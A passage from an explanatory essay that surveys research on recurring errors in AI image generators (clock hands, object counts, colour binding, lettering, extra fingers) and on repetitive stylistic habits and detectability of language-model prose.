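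Attaching a drawing of the three dials raised the share of fully correct pictures to 75 percent, while describing each hand's position in words did not help. MAI Image 2.5 left every clock at 10:10 when it had only text but set every clock correctly when it had the drawing. It could evidently draw the hands at other angles, so its failure was one of performance rather than competence. Two OpenAI models, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, got every clock right from text alone.

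Cazzaniga mentions full wine glasses as a similar case. Photographs usually show wine glasses partly filled, and generators have had trouble filling them to the brim. When they fail, they draw the more familiar image, just as GPT-4 gave the more familiar number, 30, when it counted 29 letters.

### Colours, numbers and letters

A prompt such as "a red sheep driving a white car" tests whether an image generator applies each colour only to the right object. Researchers call this binding. The prompt is adapted from one in *FineGRAIN* (2025), a list of typical failures. *GenEval* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to swap the colours of two objects or let one colour spread into the background. People also make binding errors when they see several coloured shapes for a fraction of a second, but someone drawing a sheep can finish it before starting on the car.

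Numbers are another weak point. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, propose a simple model of why larger ones go wrong. Suppose that a picture has room for M objects and that each of the n requested objects lands in a random place. Objects that land in the same place merge, so the expected number of visible objects is

M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

If each object lands at random in one of 100 positions, some will overlap, so a request for 5 yields 4.9 on average, a request for 20 yields 18.2, and a request for 50 yields 39.5. A person avoids this problem by seeing which positions are already full. This model of placement predicts that a regular layout will help, and prompts that asked for a grid did score higher than those that asked for a random arrangement, at 0.45 against 0.32, where 1 is exact.

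But merging can't be the whole explanation, because a larger request would then never produce fewer objects. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, found that the model FLUX.1-dev typically drew one or two objects when the prompt asked for thirty. They changed the number in the prompt but kept the starting noise the same. For requests of two to eight objects, the larger request produced more objects in 80 to 99 percent of the image pairs whose counts differed. For requests of 12 to 25, the figure was 57 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 78 percent for Qwen-Image. A figure of 50 percent would mean no relation.

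Both models were usually wrong with large numbers. Qwen-Image drew the right number of objects in 21 percent of pictures and Stable Diffusion in 4 percent. No one could tell from a single wrong count that Qwen-Image was following the number loosely and Stable Diffusion was hardly following it at all. When the researchers put a faint grid of the objects in Stable Diffusion's starting noise, it drew the right number in 59 percent of pictures. As with the clocks, the model had more trouble turning words into a layout than drawing the layout. People also made mistakes when counting this many objects. The first two people to count each picture agreed on only 50 to 82 percent of the pictures.

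Garbled lettering has at least two likely causes. A generator can draw strokes that look like letters without producing a word, just as it can draw good fingers without producing a good hand. Also, the part of the generator that processes the prompt may receive tokens instead of letters. Researchers at Google showed in 2022 that generators spelled better when this part received individual characters.

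In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison asked one of Google's Nano Banana models for a picture of a forest fair. Two banners in the picture read "FOREE'S FESTIVAL" and "FOREST FIVAL" (Willison, 2026). Someone who believed in a wrong spelling would probably have used it twice, so this looks more like a slip than a mistake. The second banner leaves out the "est" in "festival", which had just appeared in "forest". People copying text sometimes skip a repeated group of letters in the same way.

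### What the newest generators get wrong

Image generators still made errors in hands and bodies in 2026. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people mark the defects in 600 pictures from Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. According to most participants, only about 6 percent of the pictures of people or hands had no defect (18 of about 300), compared with about 45 percent of the pictures of objects and scenes (136 of about 300). The prompts were deliberately complicated, and the defects included much more than fingers. People also notice small faults in faces and hands more readily than in objects, so the real difference in quality may be smaller. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) likewise found that the obvious faults in its Midjourney pictures appeared most often in hands and limbs.

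All nine systems that Wadhwa and colleagues tested got worse at counting as the number of objects rose. None of the five commercial systems scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100 objects. But the study's OpenAI pictures date from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, and people disagreed a lot about the counts in such crowded pictures.

Lettering has improved much more. In *Which AI image generator should I use?*, the blogger dantaylorwatt asked several generators in 2026 to reproduce quotations from a speech given that January, too recent for them to have memorised. FLUX.2, Reve and Seedream got the words right, and the remaining errors he describes were mainly in the quotation marks.

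Image generators still have difficulty with spatial relations. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) gave models spatial problems to answer with a picture. The best model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, scored 54.5, while people scored 87.8. High scores on easier tests may not hold when the prompts are reworded. According to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a generator trained on the prompts of one standard test became less accurate when researchers changed their wording.

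Generated videos can also contain errors of motion. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, from early 2025, Motamed and colleagues had several video generators continue films of simple physical events. No generator scored above 30 on a scale where 100 represents the agreement between two real recordings of the same event. How realistic a video looked was unrelated to its score. Those generators are now nearly two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current generators perform, but the result shows that a video, like a still picture, can look realistic and still get the physics wrong.

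### Planning first, or drawing without noise

Some newer systems write a plan before they draw. The plan should prevent errors that come from misunderstanding the request, but if an error comes from turning words into a layout, the plan should be right and the picture still wrong. An example in *UReason* (2026) fits the second case. The prompt described a cup of iced coffee after the customer had drunk all the liquid. The model wrote that the cup was "empty except for the ice", and then drew brown liquid in it. In six of Cazzaniga's early test pictures, the requested time appeared as text on the clock while the hands stayed at 10:10. These errors resemble slips, since the written intention was correct.

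Google's Parti builds pictures from tokens instead of removing noise, and *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) lists its failures. Colours spread to the wrong objects, lettering came out garbled, and it had trouble with a request for a glass without orange juice. Diffusion models make the same errors, so the errors don't require denoising. They more likely come from what the two designs share, such as how they process prompts and the pictures they are trained on.

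An image generator that draws in sequence might be less likely to add extra fingers, because it can use the fingers it has already drawn when it produces the next one. OpenAI says the image generator in GPT-4o works this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that in June 2025 it produced all five pictures in a bet about complicated prompts, including one of a fox wearing lipstick. Earlier models had left out the lipstick. But GPT-4o also differed from those models in size and training, so its success doesn't show that the new design was responsible. A fair test would train both designs on the same photographs of hands and compare how often each draws the wrong number of fingers.

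### What the sixth finger revealed

Even thousands of good portraits could not show which of three simple accounts of image generators is correct, because all three predict good portraits. A generator might reproduce whole stored photographs. It might work from a plan of the body with a fixed number of parts, as a person does. Or it might fit together details that are plausible side by side, without keeping track of the whole.

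A realistic hand with six fingers is very improbable under the first two. Almost no photograph shows such a hand, and an artist skilled enough to paint realistic knuckles knows how many fingers a hand has. The correct parts of the picture matter as much as the error. If the skin and light had been crude too, a young child could have drawn the hand, and it would have been much weaker evidence about how the generator worked. But the sixth finger alone could not show whether smooth estimates or small areas were responsible. To find out, researchers needed models whose training pictures and starting noise they controlled.

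In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) took generated pictures with sound anatomy, spoiled one part of each, such as a hand, and trained two existing generators to prefer the sound version. Both generators then made fewer anatomical errors, although their design had not changed, so the design did not make all of those errors inevitable.

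A generator that reliably draws five fingers may be keeping track of the number, or it may have learned the usual shape of a hand more firmly. A prompt for a hand with seven fingers would help to distinguish the two. A generator that tracks the number should draw seven, while one that has only learned the usual shape should keep drawing five, as some models keep drawing clocks at 10:10. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* describes a similar test from July 2025. GPT-4o could draw a cat with human hands, but when the prompt asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings instead of its own, it drew both kinds of wings, and two corrections did not fix the problem.

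## Lapses of taste in prose

A lapse of taste, such as a bad simile, is a choice that isn't false but that competent readers find unfitting, stale or overdone. Other competent readers may disagree, and nobody can check for a lapse of taste the way they can count the fingers on a hand or look up a book in a catalogue.

On a common view, a human writer's lapses are occasional and personal, while a model writes evenly, repeats the same stylistic faults in text after text, and gets facts wrong. Two invented passages illustrate the contrast. The first imitates a person:

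> The ferry was late again, which gave my uncle time to explain the tides to a man from Leeds who hadn't asked. The sea lay there like an enormous grey trifle. Then the boat came and we got on.

The second, also invented, imitates a model:

> The ferry emerged from the mist, carrying the weight of unspoken years. For my uncle, the crossing was not just a journey but a homecoming. He had always understood the tides, and he knew that the highest ones came at the half moon.

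Few other writers would have thought of the trifle, and some readers may like it. Nothing in the second passage is as odd, but its first two sentences could open a story about almost anyone. The passage's last sentence is false, because the highest tides come around the new and full moon.

Factual errors don't distinguish models from people very well, because human authors often misreport their sources too. The claim that models and people differ in their stylistic errors needs separate evidence that models repeat the same faults and people don't.

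### What professional writers changed

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu asked 18 writers with graduate training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The models wrote from instructions based on published paragraphs, mostly fiction from The New Yorker, and were told to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight for each paragraph of roughly 200 words, and sorted them into seven categories.

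| Fault | Example from the models' paragraphs | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | "seemed to amplify" instead of "amplified" | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Several thoughts run together in one long sentence | 20% |
| Needless exposition | An expressway described as "a concrete behemoth" | 18% |
| Cliché | A realisation that "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of detail or inconsistent tense | "a residue of weary resilience" | 17% together |

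The models' prose was less even than people commonly think, since almost half the edits corrected awkward wording or poor sentence structure. But the three models had much the same faults in similar proportions, and the writers rated the models' paragraphs about equally.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made about six. The passages they marked overlapped by an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. They sometimes objected to the same words for different reasons. All three marked a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and one called it needless exposition.

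The study also found that "unspoken" appeared in about 15 percent of the models' paragraphs, and that phrases such as "mix of" and "weight of" were frequent there but rare or absent in the human originals. This comparison is better evidence that the models write differently from people than the number of edits is, because the writers did not edit any human paragraphs. They might have found plenty to change in those too, although magazine editors had already revised them.

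### Whether readers agree about slop

Readers often call poor machine-written text "slop". For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the term. The experts often mentioned repetition and irrelevance, but seven also mentioned factual errors, so "slop" covers more than lapses of taste.

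Three copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to questions. They first judged whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages. For the articles, the passages marked by any two editors overlapped by 0.64 to 0.80, but their overall verdicts agreed only about as often as expected by chance (κ between −0.12 and 0.11). Competent readers seem able to object to the same sentences and still disagree about whether the whole text is bad. However, the overlap figures aren't corrected for chance, and people who mark a lot of text will sometimes mark the same places by accident.

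Some of the articles were by human journalists, and readers found signs of slop in those as well.

### Words that surged in scientific papers

Some habits of model prose can be seen only by counting words across many texts. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, looked for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. It estimated that language models had processed at least 10 percent of the 2024 abstracts. One abstract from 2023 contained the phrases "delve into the intricacies" and "enzymatic labyrinth".

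Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the method to the full text of 1.2 million papers, using 379 marker words. One of these is simply "these". From the trend before ChatGPT, they expected it in 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50 percent. The extra 17 points must come from abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. If models affect abstracts with and without it equally often, they must have affected at least

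(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

or a quarter of all abstracts. Using many marker words together raises the estimate. By the end of 2025, 89 percent of papers showed signs of a model's help somewhere in the text.

The calculation assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. Some people may have picked up words from models, and others have started to avoid those words. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are smaller than the effect of direct editing. Their estimate broadly agrees with surveys in which researchers report using models.

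The word "these" is not a lapse of taste, and finding it in a single abstract is almost no evidence that a model edited the text. About 33% of human abstracts contain it, so even if every model-edited abstract did, the word would be only about three times as likely to appear in a model-edited abstract as in a human one.

### How alike different models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 percent of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: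 Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

In an earlier study, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group seemed to compare it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 percent of the answers. In data from the original study, the river appeared in 90.2 percent of answers and weaving in only 3.3 percent. The models did give similar answers, but with one dominant metaphor rather than two.

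Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. Among pairs of answers that responded to the same request with quite different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

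A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody had put the same request to people. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a thousand of them, if asked for a metaphor, might do so nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most participants had used a language model.

### The newest models

The latest models have partly different faults from the models of 2024. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrase "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language technology papers in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. Papers that OpenAI's models wrote from real titles and abstracts used it even more often. The paper also cites an industry study in which GPT-6 Astra corrected an idea that nobody had put forward, or used similar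 contrasts, about 12 times as often as human authors.

Two of the researchers read examples of "rather than" without knowing where they came from. Almost none of the 2019 uses annoyed them, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses did, and they seldom agreed on which ones. Each reader found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers, as one would expect from the frequency alone. A paper of 7,000 words contains about seven uses, and if each has a one in ten chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent.

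The habit also appears in Mandarin. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports that five models used the equivalent of "not X but Y" between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as people. In 53 percent of the models' uses, the context gave no reason to reject X. The same was true of 11 of the 33 human examples.

Individual models also have their own faults. In *SlopBench* (2026), which scored 18 recent models, Mistral Large repeated its openings far more than the others, Claude Fable 5 tended to write too much, and GPT-5.4 Mini had the flattest sentence rhythm. On some tasks, however, different models opened their responses the same way. For one follow-up email, 78 percent of the responses began with the same five tokens, though the median share across tasks was 20 percent. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) argues that each model has an idiolect, the linguist's term for one person's way of using a language. For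 example, safety disclaimers appeared in 46 percent of Claude 4.5 Haiku's texts and in 0.2 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

Models' longer stories are alike in plot as well as in wording. In *StoryScope* (2026), Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues compared 10,272 published stories with versions that five recent models wrote from summaries of the same premises. The models tended to explain their themes and keep to a single tidy plot, while the human authors used more flashbacks and left their characters' choices more morally ambiguous. A classifier given only such narrative features, and nothing about style, scored 93 out of 100 at distinguishing human stories from machine ones. It did about as well after the researchers edited the stories for style.

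The human stories also varied more than the models', but this comparison favours people because it sets many authors against five models. A single novelist's stories might also cluster. A fairer test would compare many stories by one person with many by one model.

### Why training favours the typical

Post-training often relies on people who compare two answers and pick the better one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to choose the more familiar text, and call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things they have encountered before or can process easily.

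To put this into a formula, the researchers split the reward for an answer into its real quality and a bonus for being typical:

reward = quality + α × log p

Here p is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training, and α is the strength of the bias. Training raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, and β sets the strength of that penalty. Among answers of equal quality, the best compromise is to raise each probability to a power and rescale:

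p′ᵢ = pᵢ^γ / Σⱼ pⱼ^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If there is any bias towards the typical, α is positive and γ is greater than one, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose that three equally good openings for a story start with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so each probability is squared. The squares, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, add up to 0.46, and dividing each by 0.46 gives the middle column of the table.

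| | Before training | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opening | 60% | 78% | 97% |
| Second opening | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Third opening | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Chance that two stories open the same way | 46% | 65% | 94% |

The formula is the same as the one for temperature, with γ in place of 1/τ, but it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens.

To test whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* doesn't derive γ for any commercial model from these figures, and they wouldn't be enough on their own because γ also depends on β. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, and raters may have had a good reason to choose the typical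 answer if it was clearer.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest a related cause that doesn't require raters to have bad taste. A rater who sees "rather than" once in a short answer may reasonably like the precision it adds, but never sees the phrase forty times in one paper, or the same metaphor in a thousand conversations. Training therefore gives the model no signal that repetition makes prose worse.

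Sharpening doesn't explain every recurring fault. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes one with a much more specific source. Models often write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse, and Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can also be more varied than the human text they should match, depending on the model and the data.

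A model can still produce less typical answers after training. Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, and each time it told the same one, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. When they asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. Asking this way increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The repetition is therefore largely a failure of performance rather than competence.

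### What people write and what they prefer

Human lapses can be systematic too. A phrase becomes a cliché when many people overuse it, and models learned their clichés from human text. One of the writers who edited the models' paragraphs objected to "seem to" before a verb and recalled that many writing teachers had warned against it, which suggests that the habit was common among students. If choosing the familiar text is a lapse of taste, the raters in the 6,874 pairs shared it.

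People may also prefer a model's writing to their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited a model's version of it. They preferred the model's version in 63 percent of 4,503 cases. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) mentions a study by Porter and Machery in which non-expert readers rated poems by GPT-3.5 above those of well-known poets on several qualities.

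Experts chose the models' prose less often than other readers did until the models received extra training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words that trained writers and models wrote in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Twenty-eight experts with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers judged the passages in pairs, without knowing who had written them. The researchers later trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, and repeated the comparison. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons that the model's passage won, calculated from the study's odds ratios.

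| | Models with instructions and examples | Model trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, expert readers | 27% | 58% |
| Writing quality, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Likeness to the author, expert readers | 29% | 74% |
| Likeness to the author, general readers | 51% | 80% |

The extra training also removed most of the recognisable habits. A commercial detector identified 97 percent of the earlier passages as machine-written, but only 3 percent of the later ones. Before the extra training, the density of clichés partly explained why the experts disliked passages that looked machine-written, but afterwards it had no clear effect. Generating text one token at a time therefore does not inevitably produce these stylistic faults.

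This is strong evidence that model prose isn't always worse, but readers compared only two short passages at a time. Like the training, such a test can't detect whether the fiftieth passage uses the same image as the first. Before the extra training, the experts also agreed only moderately about quality (κ = 0.41), and the general readers hardly agreed at all (κ = 0.08).

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers learned that they had preferred a passage written by a model. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing.

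### What experienced readers recognise

Some readers are very good at telling AI prose from human prose, at least in journalism. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed people 300 articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article, though they had received no training or feedback.

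On the first 60 articles, the researchers also tested four people who rarely or never used models for writing. These readers labelled 57 percent of the machine articles as machine-written, but also 52 percent of the human ones, a ratio of 1.1. The experienced readers labelled 93 percent of the machine articles and 4 percent of the human ones as machine-written, a ratio of 23. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident in their answers as the experienced ones.

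Both groups read the same articles, so the difference must come from what they had read before. Inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word, while experienced ones knew from other machine texts which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 percent. They also noticed invented quotations in which every expert spoke the same way.

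Only one of the five remarked on the names, though "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 percent of Claude's. Neither name is a bad choice in itself, so a recurring feature can help to identify a model without being a lapse of taste. Faultless grammar was another such clue.

One of the readers relied on contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and caught only 17 percent of o1-pro's articles, which contained both. When the experienced readers mistook a journalist's article for AI writing, it was often because it contained a word such as "delve". Clues also go out of date. *StoryScope* notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer long dashes than earlier models did.

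### One cliché and a thousand

A single cliché is weak evidence about who wrote a text, because people and models both use clichés. Suppose that a phrase appears in 15 percent of a model's paragraphs and 5 percent of people's. The phrase is then three times as likely to appear in a paragraph if the model wrote it, which is too little to accuse anyone. In a thousand paragraphs, the phrase should appear in about 150 if the model wrote them all and about 50 if different people did. If the paragraphs are independent, finding it in 150 is more than 10³⁰ times as probable with the model as the author.

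Repetition of a phrase is evidence of a common source, which could be an author, an editor, a fashion or a model. If one person wrote a thousand paragraphs containing the same phrase, that person might just be fond of it. Repetition points more strongly to a model when the writers have no connection with each other, much as dozens of identical misprints in different papers pointed to copying. Even then, the phrase's frequency has to be compared with how often people use it without a model. A thousand comparisons of time to a river might only show that the writers had all grown up with the same metaphor.

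An odd lapse can reveal more than a common one. If two anonymous stories both compared the sea to an enormous grey trifle, a reader would have good reason to suspect that the same person wrote them, or at least that one writer had read the other.
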